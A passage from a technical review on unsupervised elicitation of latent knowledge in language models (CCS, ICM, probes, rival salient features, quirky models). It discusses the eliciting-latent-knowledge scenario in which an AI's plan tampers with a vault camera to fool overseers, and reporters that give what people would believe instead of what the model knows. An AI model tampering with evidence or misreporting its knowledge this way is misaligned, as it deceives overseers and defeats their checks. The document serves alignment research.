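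A common explanation for such a result is that politics was more salient to the model than truth. This explanation is circular if "salient" only means "whatever the search found", a problem researchers can avoid by measuring salience before they run the search.

### Measuring salience without a label search

Salience is how readily a model uses a feature to explain a set of labels, compared with other features. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They showed GPT-3 models 16 labeled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. For instance, every text labeled 1 might be a positive film review and every text labeled 0 a negative restaurant review, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or topic. They then asked the models to label 1,200 examples where the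 two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. The share that a model labels by sentiment measures how salient sentiment is compared with topic, and 50 percent means no preference.

Both models generally preferred sentiment to topic, length and punctuation, with a wide margin over most of them. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the base model tended to label by surface features, such as whether all the question's words appeared in the passage, while an instruction-tuned version labeled by the answer. On a set of online comments, neither model clearly preferred toxicity to features such as length. Whether a feature is salient therefore depends on the feature it is compared with, the model and the prompt.

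In terms of the earlier two-concept example, the test measures the combined effect of the initial odds between the concepts and how reliably the model recognizes each one. Suppose each label that fits both concepts has probability 0.99 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The odds on the first concept grow by a factor of (0.99/0.9)¹⁶, or about 4.6, after 16 such labels, and by a factor of about 40 billion after 256. If the model recognizes a feature only slightly more reliably than truth, its labels could therefore follow truth in a short prompt but strongly favor the feature in a long one.

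*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a related distinction between how well a feature predicts the labels and how available it is to the model. In its experiments with supervised training, deep networks relied on available features more than was statistically justified. An unsupervised search is more vulnerable to this error because it has no outside labels to count against an available but irrelevant feature.

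The wording of the prompt can steer a model away from the salient feature, but possibly not by much. When Si and colleagues told the base model in plain language which feature to use, its use of that feature changed by an average of only +1.6 or −2.4 percentage points, depending on which of two features they asked for. The same instructions changed the instruction-tuned model's use of the features by 12 and 24 points. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words related to the intended feature, such as "positive" and "negative", worked better on the base model, with gains of 12 and 16 points. These models are old, but ICM and most related methods also use base models and rely on the prompt to specify which feature the developers want.

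### Why checks for constant labels miss it

Suppose a search on Alpaca labels "A is better than B" as "True" whenever A is the longer response. For each pair of responses, exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" is then labeled "True", so the labels satisfy the logical consistency constraint. The labels are also evenly split, so they earn the full entropy bonus, and balancing the labels in each prompt changes nothing. Repeating the search from other starting points may produce the same labels, which would look reassuring. In the coupling model, labels that follow such a feature score exactly as well as constant labels, but the safeguards exclude only the constant ones.

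GSM8K's constraint rules out some rival features but not others. Labeling every solution over 100 words "True" would often accept two different answers to the same problem, which the constraint forbids, but labeling only the longest solution to each problem "True" would satisfy it. The TruthfulQA constraint rules out many more rival features, but only because it relies on the golden labels.

### A proof that consistency cannot single out truth

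Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) first stated the problem clearly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They studied CCS, whose designers had argued that few features besides truth would give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly.

Let h(q) be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe that scores the "Yes" version as p⁺ = h(q) and the "No" version as p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two terms that CCS minimizes are then

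(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h(q) − h(q))² = 0

min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

Since h(q) is always 0 or 1, one of the two scores is always 0, which makes the second term zero. A probe that tracks letter counts therefore does as well on the objective as one that tracks the truth. For 256 questions, 2²⁵⁶ labelings get a perfect score.

A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. It shows that for any probe and any labeling, there is another probe that gives those labels and has the same loss, provided the loss uses a corrected confidence term. The new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the old probe's answer differs from the labeling. This reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term unchanged, because p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only changes sign before it is squared. The original confidence term rewards only scores near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it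 to treat scores near 1 the same way. The replacement leaves this corrected term unchanged too.

The theorems show only that the CCS objective itself gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth. They don't show that CCS will find letter counts, because a real probe is a simple function of the model's activations, which may not contain that information in a usable form. Which of the available features the probe finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

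Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, help explain what it finds instead. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction, shifted so that each averages zero. The variance of the gap between them is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, as confidence requires. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, as consistency requires. CCS therefore tends to favor directions along which the gap varies a lot, and Laurito and colleagues use this variance as their definition of salience. Under this definition, the claim that CCS favors salient features could turn out to be false, but the same claim about the PCA probe would be circular, because that probe returns the direction of highest variance. Farquhar and colleagues found that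 CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA does not use logical consistency.

### Random words and an invented opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what unsupervised probes detect in practice, using IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. The correct label was whether a review was positive. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. PCA and a simple clustering method separated the reviews by the added word. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did the same, some with 100 percent accuracy.

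This is a harsh test, because the researchers read the model's activations at the last word of the text, which was the added word. In their next, more realistic experiment, they introduced a character, Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review whether Alice thought it was positive. They chose her opinion at random, but the probes predicted it accurately and no longer predicted the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and in the 11-billion-parameter T5. An instruction-tuned version of T5 was more resistant, so they repeated the opinion five times.

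In a third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on that text, but described her as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, while still doing well on other topics. PCA and the clustering method mostly stayed correct.

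Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, the probes could instead be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the proposed answer. Either way, they don't detect the sentiment of the review.

The size of these effects varies between models. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with Mistral-7B, where CCS scored 53 percent on sentiment with random words added and 56 percent with Alice's opinion added. But only a few of the probes in the Alice experiment tracked her opinion, and most tracked neither her opinion nor the sentiment. Probes on other models tracked her opinion more often, though less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of three models.

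### Whether mutual predictability solves the problem

Wen and colleagues cite this criticism and write that ICM "addresses this challenge by introducing mutual predictability". This is partly right, because the proof about arbitrary features doesn't apply to ICM. A language model can't predict labels based on letter counts unless it can detect that rule from the other examples. Mutual predictability rules out nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ labelings that CCS allows.

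The remaining labelings are those the model can easily recognize, including ones that follow salient features. Suppose a model identifies a statement's political leaning with 95 percent confidence but judges its factual accuracy with only 65 percent. Once the other labels make the pattern clear, labels for 256 statements that follow the model's political judgments have a total log probability of 256 × log 0.95 ≈ −13, while labels that follow its factual judgments total 256 × log 0.65 ≈ −110. The political labels therefore score much higher on mutual predictability.

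A prompt that asks about facts raises the initial odds that the labels follow facts, but those odds have little effect on a score that predicts each label from all the others. If the labels follow politics, each one has probability 0.95 under the political explanation and, on average, about 0.48 under the factual one. Each label then roughly doubles the odds on politics, so ten labels cancel initial odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of facts. A search that starts with factual labels could still keep them, even though they don't have the highest score, because they also make one another more probable.

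The direct evidence from ICM is limited. Wen and colleagues designed the task with poems about the sun to be impossible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the poems in pairs, with the sun in only one of each, and ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem the researchers preferred. They conclude that ICM can't elicit concepts that aren't salient to the model, but the main evidence that this concept wasn't salient is that ICM failed to find it. The test by Si and colleagues would avoid this circular reasoning. One could show the model pairs in which the better-written poem also mentions the sun, then see which feature it follows when the two conflict.

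An accuracy of 50 percent also doesn't show which feature ICM followed. It is encouraging, though, that ICM did not follow the word "sun", which divided the data evenly, as "Banana" did. Farquhar and colleagues expected that later methods could avoid such trivial distractions, but thought they would remain vulnerable to subtler ones, particularly the beliefs of people whom the model can simulate.

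Moral questions are a harder case because several standards may fit the same judgments. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM on four language models and compared its labels with crowd workers' judgments. ICM improved agreement most on everyday right and wrong, from 65 to 86 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67 to 96 percent for Mistral-7B. It improved agreement least on utilitarian questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, from 52 to 60 percent for Llama and from 49 to 60 percent for Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues think the utilitarian questions are harder because they involve weighing consequences. ICM's labels may instead follow ordinary social approval whichever question it gets. Distinguishing these explanations would require examples where the more pleasant experience is also the less respectable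 one.

They also report that ICM reduced failures to affirm human rights from about 12 percent for base models to 4.1 percent. Every statement in this test asserts that some group has or should have a right, and the test counts how often a model fails to agree. Labeling everything "True" would produce no failures, so the improvement could partly reflect a drift toward giving every statement the same label.

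In an informal replication of ICM, a commenter on the announcement by Wen and colleagues had the model explain its labels after every 100 calls. On TruthfulQA, it described the two groups as well-supported claims and popular myths. On a set of everyday dilemmas, its explanations settled on a contrast between restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, duty-bound risk-taking on the other. The commenter compared this to PCA, which finds a major source of variation whether or not it is the one the user wants. This is a single anecdote, and a model's explanation of its labels may not match how it chose them.

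### What coherent errors do to a model

ICM's labels work better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison to rule out the possibility that any reasonably accurate labels would work as well as golden ones. They suspect that ICM's labels do better because those labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's wrong labels probably match the model's misunderstandings.

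Such errors can harm training more than random ones. Suppose 20 percent of the labels in a large dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, about four in five labels are right for every kind of statement, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind can still be right about all of them. If the errors are all on popular medical myths, the model learns the myths and gets that 20 percent wrong.

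*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving models that process images and text, makes the same distinction. Label errors that don't depend on the input leave the best solution unchanged up to a substantial error rate, while errors concentrated on the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports an experiment with both kinds of error, using models that learned to handle progressively longer numbers by training on their own answers. The models still performed well when up to 80 percent of the training data had random labels, but they did worse after training on their own answers than after training on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy.

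These results appear to contradict ICM's, but the settings differ. Wen and colleagues put the labels in a prompt, where the model has to recognize a task it can already do. Random errors make the task harder to recognize, and a prompt with at most a few hundred examples limits how much they can average out. In training, the model can also learn the errors.

Coherent labels should produce worse results than random labels when they follow the wrong feature. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 61 percent accuracy with random labels. Labels that consistently favored longer solutions would, like random labels, be about 50 percent accurate if length were unrelated to correctness. But a model trained on them would learn to judge by length, and its accuracy on new problems would fall toward 50 percent.

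### Rival features in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data with rival features, using Llama 3.1 8B. For the math problems, they paired one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was more correct. They then added one of three features, always at random. The feature was a professor's answer that matched one of the solutions, unusual punctuation in one solution, or one solution written in the past or future tense.

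They also used two datasets in which the features were already present. LIAR contains political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains news-site comments labeled for qualities such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

| Question in the prompt | Rival feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which math solution is more correct? | A professor's agreement | Most methods lose more than 10 points |
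| Which math solution is more correct? | Punctuation | Most methods stay within 5 points |
| Which math solution is more correct? | Tense | Most methods stay within 2 points |
| Is the statement factually correct? | Political leaning | Only ensembles of PCA probes follow the facts more than politics |
| Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | Only bootstrapped prompting clearly follows the prompt |

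When the prompt asked about political leaning or toxicity instead, the methods did well. Canavan and colleagues infer that these features are more salient than factual accuracy and sexual explicitness, and that a professor's agreement is more salient than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same results it is supposed to explain. Measuring salience separately would let them use it to predict the results.

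The professor also differs from the other distractions because a professor's opinion is normally good evidence. Suppose Llama assigns a 70 percent probability to its own choice of solution and a 90 percent probability to a professor being right. When the two conflict, the odds favor the professor by 9 to 2.3, or about 3.9 to 1. Llama would then always choose the professor's answer and score 50 percent, even if no label influenced any other. That would be reasonable for an ordinary professor, but this one is right only half the time. Golden labels could reveal this, unlike labels that copy the professor.

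The search for labels does not seem to fully explain the LIAR result, because the easy-to-hard probe, which trains only on number comparisons, also followed political leaning more than factual accuracy. This suggests that politics affects the same activations in Llama that track truth in arithmetic, at least on political claims. Llama may also lack the information needed to classify many of the statements as true or false, while their political leaning is often clear from the wording.

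Labels can follow another salient feature even more easily when the questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues report that, on a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to distinguish math from politics, so its scores depended on which dataset an example came from, a feature the experimenters had created by combining two datasets.

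None of these experiments ran ICM. They used bootstrapped prompting, a substitute that needs less compute and increases mutual predictability only indirectly, if at all. Its failure on LIAR is some evidence against the claim that mutual predictability solves the problem, but not proof that ICM would fail there. ICM's score could simply be computed for two existing sets of LIAR labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. If the political labels scored higher even with a prompt about facts, a better search for high-scoring labels would make the results worse. Neither paper reports this comparison.

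### Ensembles, easy labels and clustering

An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or directions found by PCA. In one version, each probe in turn labels the training set and gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, or −1 if it doesn't. This stops the probes from canceling out, but it favors agreement with the majority. If more of the probes respond to politics than to truth, the ensemble will probably respond more to politics too.

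Another version weights each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons. Those comparisons don't involve politics or professors, so a probe that tracks only a feature of that kind gains no extra weight, even if nobody knows that the feature exists. The weighting is fairly weak, however. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of one at 0.5, but if one of 128 probes is at 0.9 and the rest are at 0.5, that probe gets only about 30 percent of the total weight.

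Only ensembles of PCA probes followed the facts on LIAR, and they still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. They may have helped on LIAR because politics dominated only a few of the many directions. If so, scaling all the probes to have equal influence should have helped further, but it made the results worse when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the math problems with the professor.

They also trained a probe on the CCS objective and the labeled number comparisons together. The probe could then learn from the unlabeled data which features matter in the new task, while the easy labels kept it from relying on irrelevant ones. But a direction that responds to both truth and politics would still do well on the number comparisons. The mixed methods sometimes beat the others, but none reliably did. The best method varied by dataset, so a developer without golden labels wouldn't know which to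 choose.

Cluster normalization is a method for removing rival features before training a probe to detect truth. "Banana" can distract a probe even though the word appears in both the positive and the negative version of a review, and so would seem to cancel out when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may also represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in its activations is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The positive version of a "Banana" review then scores +1 and the negative version −1, while the scores are reversed for a "Shed" review. Each review gets two opposite, confident scores, as CCS requires, but which version scores higher depends only on the added word.

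Ordinary normalization doesn't remove this feature, because the positive versions average zero across the whole dataset and subtracting that average changes nothing. Laurito and colleagues sort the reviews into clusters with similar activations, then normalize each cluster separately. In a cluster that contains only "Banana" reviews, every positive version scores +1, so subtracting the average leaves zero. To avoid removing truth as well, they form the clusters from the average of each review's two versions, which should contain little information about which version is correct.

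| Added to the reviews | Probe | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalization did not noticeably help with the professor's opinion. This may be because the professor gives a different number for each problem, whereas Alice's opinion always takes one of two fixed forms. The model has to compare the professor's number with both solutions to tell which one the professor supports, so problems where the professor supports the first solution may not form their own cluster.

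The method also depends on each cluster containing both true and false statements. If a cluster contains only true statements, subtracting its averages removes the information about truth, just as it does when CCS trains on a dataset with only one class. This could easily happen when a rival feature correlates with truth. If 95 percent of the statements from one source were true and 95 percent of those from another were false, clustering by source would split a balanced dataset into two badly unbalanced ones.

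## Which safeguards carry over to eliciting latent knowledge

What people believe is probably the hardest rival feature to rule out. It matches the truth on most questions, and benchmarks can rarely be used to distinguish the two because their golden labels come from people. Human beliefs and the truth differ on the questions that motivate unsupervised elicitation, where the model has learned the correct answer but people would get it wrong.

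### What the model knows and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People approve plans whose predicted video shows the diamond in its place. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a fake screen in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way, so its internal state includes the information that the diamond is gone even though the video looks fine.

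The proposed solution is a reporter, an added output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers can train it only on cases they understand well enough to label, and two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way nobody could detect, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes".

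Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to clear-cut failures, where the question is about something concrete, the model understands the words, and its predictions depend on the correct answer. This avoids most disputes about what it means for a model to know something.

Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, because a human simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better than a direct translator. ICM avoids this by using no human labels, but its search could still settle on the labels a human simulator would give.

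### Why labels that follow human belief could score well

The argument rests on four premises: human belief is consistent, balanced, well represented in training text, and predictable.

Labels can be consistent without being accurate. When people guessed the gender of blog authors for Wen and colleagues, their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 percent were correct on the test examples and 53.8 percent on the training examples. Farquhar and colleagues argue that anyone's beliefs tend to have the consistency properties of knowledge, so a method that checks for more of these properties may still find the beliefs of some person or group.

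Labels are automatically balanced in tasks like Alpaca, because anyone who ranks two responses labels one of the mirrored claims true and the other false. In most other tasks, people accept some claims and reject others, so their labels are far from constant.

A base model also represents human beliefs well, since it learns by predicting what people write. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and for various superstitions, because these help to predict internet text.

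Predictability is the least certain premise, and it decides which labeling scores higher. Suppose people are wrong about 51 of the 256 claims in a dataset. When the labels follow human belief and the other labels make that pattern clear, the model gives each label a probability of 0.95. When the labels follow the truth, it gives 0.95 to each label on the 205 claims people get right but only 0.80 on the 51 they get wrong. Mutual predictability is then 256 × log 0.95 = −13.1 for human belief and 205 × log 0.95 + 51 × log 0.80 = −21.9 for the truth. The 205 claims add the same amount to both totals, so the truth would score higher if the model were surer of the facts on the other 51 than of people's mistakes about them.

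Even a labeling with the lower score can be a fixed point. Suppose we prompt the model for facts, and this makes it favor truth over human belief by 100 to 1 before it sees any labels. On a claim that people get wrong, a label matching human belief has probability 0.95 if the labels follow belief and 0.20 if they follow the truth, so each such label multiplies the odds on belief by 4.75. Three of these labels outweigh the prompt, since 4.75³ is about 107. Because the model predicts each label from the others, the human-belief labeling is stable in this example if people are wrong about at least four claims. If they are wrong about only one, the other labels fit belief and truth equally well, and the prompt leads the model to the true answer.

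### Reasons to expect the truth to win

One objection is that a model can predict text better by representing the facts than by representing what people believe, because text often records what actually happened, such as the output of a program or the result of an experiment. The author-gender task supports this. ICM's labels led to about 80 percent accuracy, so the resulting model must have disagreed with the annotators, who were 60 percent accurate, on at least a fifth of the examples. However, training text contains many blog posts by men and women but few guesses by strangers about the author's gender, so human belief was probably not a strong alternative to the truth on this task.

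TruthfulQA is a better test in this respect, because popular misconceptions appear throughout the training text. ICM reached about 91 percent accuracy on it, with some help from a constraint that used the golden labels. This suggests that ICM's labels did not follow popular belief. They could still have followed the beliefs of well-informed people, because the training text also contains encyclopedias and fact-checks that correct the same misconceptions.

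A clear task description might also select the truth, but the evidence is mixed. Clear prompts did not stop most methods from following political leaning on LIAR, and plain instructions barely changed which feature an older base model followed. Farquhar and colleagues got more encouraging results with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA. They compared a plain prompt with one that asked for a literal reading free of common myths, and with one that gave those instructions to a "Professor Smith". Both alternatives improved the accuracy of unsupervised probes, although the differences were less systematic on other models. They see this sensitivity as a bad sign, because a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording. Even if some wording leads to the truth, a developer without true labels can't tell which wording that is.

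Another objection is that a penalty on complexity might favor the direct translator, since it needs only to match the predictor's concepts to human ones, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that translation gets harder as the predictor grows larger and stranger, while simulating a person does not. If the predictor represented the world atom by atom, for example, even counting the people in a room would take a long calculation. They reply similarly to the idea of penalizing computing time, but consider it more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

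Simulating people may be easy for a base language model, because it has already learned to predict what they write. Experiments could partly settle whether the truth is still easier to read out of the model than what people would say.

### Evidence from "quirky" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to sometimes give a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 quirky models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

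They then trained simple probes on the models' activations. In the hardest test, they trained each probe on only the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name, and measured how well it found the right answers to the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. Following Bob's wrong answers gives an average AUROC of 0.53, and following Alice's correct ones gives 0.87. The table shows the share of that gap that each probe closed.

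| Probe | Training examples | Gap closed | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on pairs of answers | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA | All questions, both names | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions, both names | 15% | 0.58 |

Alice's answers are both correct and what the model outputs, so a probe trained on them could have learned to predict either the truth or the model's output. In the middle layers, probes mostly learned the truth. On questions of all difficulties, the best probe closed 89 percent of the gap. This supports the view that truth can be easier to read out than another signal that fits the same data.

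The last two rows are less encouraging for unsupervised elicitation. The models represented the right answers in Bob's prompts, since a probe trained there on correct labels closed 98 percent of the gap. Yet CCS closed only 15 percent when its training data mixed truthful and untruthful contexts, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of its direction meant "true". CCS did much better when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but choosing those questions requires knowing which contexts to trust, which is a form of supervision.

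Human belief is harder to separate from truth than Bob's answers are. Fine-tuning gave the models a simple rule for Bob and a name that signals when to use it, whereas human misconceptions appear throughout the pre-training text. The experiment tests whether probes can separate truth from a model's output, which is only part of separating truth from what people believe.

Later work studies more natural cases and other ways of extracting knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models whose censorship was not created for the experiment. It trains truthfulness probes with ten instructions and at every layer to find the best setup. Choosing that setup is hard without some responses already known to be true or false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained with limited supervision generalize reasonably well.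 *MechELK* (2026) again uses quirky models and also tests its method on TruthfulQA. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of attaching an outside probe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the human simulator more directly. It trains a model under several levels of oversight, tells the model which level applies, and then asks for the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator. The model is meant to extrapolate from better and better evaluators to one who knows everything the model does, but it might instead extrapolate to an extremely careful person who still lacks some of the model's knowledge. Evaluators with ordinary human limits can't check which has happened.

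### What each safeguard excludes

The safeguards against degenerate labelings work much less well against human belief.

| Safeguard | What it can exclude | Does it separate truth from human belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints | Constant labels, and features that break the rules | Not with the usual rules, which human belief satisfies |
| Entropy bonus | Constant and majority-class labels | No |
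| Several starts, keeping the best score | Labelings with a low score | Only if the truth scores higher |
| Early stopping | Collapse late in the search | Only if the labels drift from truth toward belief |
| Ensembles | Features that affect only a few probes | Only if the weights favor truth |
| Easy labeled examples | Inverted labels, and features unrelated to the easy answers | No, if people get the easy examples right |
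| Outside verification | Any labeling that fails the check | Yes, for claims it can check independently of people's opinions |

**Logical constraints** could be more useful if they covered different kinds of cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical situations, with tampering that is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports only the obvious tampering, and this mismatch reveals that it is a human simulator. A labeling search could use a similar rule. Suppose the dataset contains a faulty program twice, once on its own and once with the output of a test it fails. Both copies must have the same label because the program is the same, and nobody has to know which label is correct to apply this rule. Labels that follow people's first impressions would often break it. ICM's published constraints don't include such pairs.

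A labeling could still satisfy the rule by matching what people would believe after seeing the more revealing copy. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy for merely looking consistent always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, but they call this argument far from watertight. Even if they are right, labels that match what better-informed people believe would be an improvement.

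An **entropy bonus** depends only on the proportions of the labels. If people overlook every malicious command, their labels are all "Safe" and get the lowest possible bonus. But if the number of false alarms equals the number of missed attacks, their labels have the same proportions as the true labels and get the same bonus.

**Restarting the search several times** can find both the true labeling and the human-belief labeling if both are fixed points. Keeping only the higher-scoring one then discards useful information, because the score may favor the human-belief labeling. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, has proposed finding all the features in a model that behave like truth, which he expects to be few, and then choosing among them. Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there would be few, because it is useful for a model to represent the beliefs of many different people.

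**Early stopping** needs a rule for when to stop, and the average best round is a poor guide for any particular run. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues with school math problems, the best of 40 rounds came at around round 20 on average in all four settings they tried. They report a standard error of about 1.6 rounds across 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 16. If the best round were chosen uniformly at random, the standard deviation would be only 11.5, so many runs must have peaked near the beginning or the end.

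**Ensembles** of probes tend to track whatever most of their probes track, which may be human belief rather than truth. Weighting the probes by accuracy on easy examples doesn't fix this, because a probe that tracks human belief is as accurate on those examples as one that tracks truth.

**Easy labeled examples** also can't rule out a human simulator on their own, because a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers on them. The quirky-model results suggest that probes trained on easy examples may still generalize in the right direction.

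**Outside verification**, such as running a program or an experiment, can supply examples where people are wrong, and labels for a few of these could be valuable. In the example with 51 disputed claims, a true label on a disputed claim has probability 0.80 if labels follow the truth and 0.05 if they follow belief, so each one multiplies the odds on truth by 16, and three multiply them by about 4,000. They would help most as starting labels, before the search has added many labels that follow belief.

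Christiano and colleagues considered a version of this for the vault. A person secretly plans the tampering and then labels the result, so the labels are correct even when other observers would be fooled. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gets these labels wrong, but one that simulates a person who thinks of every trick people could devise still gets them right. Giving people AI assistants extends their understanding, but training a predictor may produce some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. A reporter could then be accurate on everything people can verify and still miss tampering that relies on things they can't.

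### Checks that need no true labels

Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised elicitation can fail silently. It might be used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody would have correct labels for that task, so a poor method might appear to work until it failed catastrophically. They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. Developers can also run several checks on the task itself.

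Counting the labels can reveal that a model gives every example the same label. If developers roughly know the true proportions, it can also reveal drift toward the majority class. But it reveals little about whether the labels match what humans believe rather than what is true.

Comparing runs from different starting points is more informative, but mainly when the runs disagree. In Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the CCS probes split into groups, which would have warned a developer that something was wrong. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, the probes largely agreed, so agreement between runs doesn't show that they found the truth.

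A developer can also test for sensitivity to a feature by inserting it at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did. This is the main sanity check they recommend for future methods, and it works without true labels because the developer knows where the feature is. In 256 examples, labels that ignore the feature should match it between about 44 and 56 percent of the time. A much higher or lower rate shows that the labels depend on it. In the experiment where Alice was an anti-capitalist, a plot showed that the activations also separated by her opinion, which accuracy alone would not have revealed because PCA still gave mostly correct answers.

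Planted opinions like Alice's are visible in the prompt, but most human beliefs are stored in the model's weights. A method could therefore ignore Alice's opinion and still follow a misconception the model learned in training. To test for that, developers can ask people to label the examples, which is usually possible even when true labels are unavailable. They can then check whether the method is reproducing these human labels, which are not assumed to be correct.

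The accuracy of the people and the search can differ by no more than the share of labels on which they disagree. If they disagree on 5 percent of examples, the search can be at most 5 percentage points more accurate than the people, so it has added little. If they disagree on 30 percent, the search is not simply copying the people, but it could be more or less accurate than they are. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. The disagreements then show people where to look more closely.

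Developers can also compare the mutual predictability of human labels with that of the labels the search found. If the human labels score higher, a better search would probably move toward human belief. If they score lower, that is somewhat reassuring, but only about the beliefs of the people who labeled the data. The same test works for constant labels or any other rival labels a developer can write down, but it can't cover a feature nobody has thought of.

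Rewording the prompt is another easy check. If two reasonable wordings of the same question produce very different labels, at least one set of labels must contain many errors, though the check doesn't show which one.

### Questions that have no answer

Developers can also include questions they know have no correct answer, which a sound method should treat as uncertain. Canavan and colleagues built such a test by mixing math solutions with political claims. They used GPT-4o mini to turn the political statements into answers to questions and to keep only claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Llama 3.1 70B then scored every item for truth.

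Let G be the truth scores on the math solutions and P the scores on the political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Their measure of relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

This measure approaches 1 when the math scores are spread widely and the political scores are all near the middle. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 0.60, even those that ranked the math solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.60 means the political scores vary two-thirds as much as the math scores.

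A probe trained on correct math labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did well. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart, but the methods without those labels didn't use it properly. CCS sorted examples by source here, which would be harder in a dataset on a single subject.

These results weaken one of Burns's ideas for separating a model's beliefs from human ones. On questions that people can't answer, he expects a feature for human belief to be close to 50–50 and a feature for the model's own belief to be confident, so a developer could choose the confident one. But if methods also give confident predictions on questions that have no answer, confidence is poor evidence of knowledge. People can also be confident about questions they can't answer, so a feature that tracks their beliefs may be confident too.

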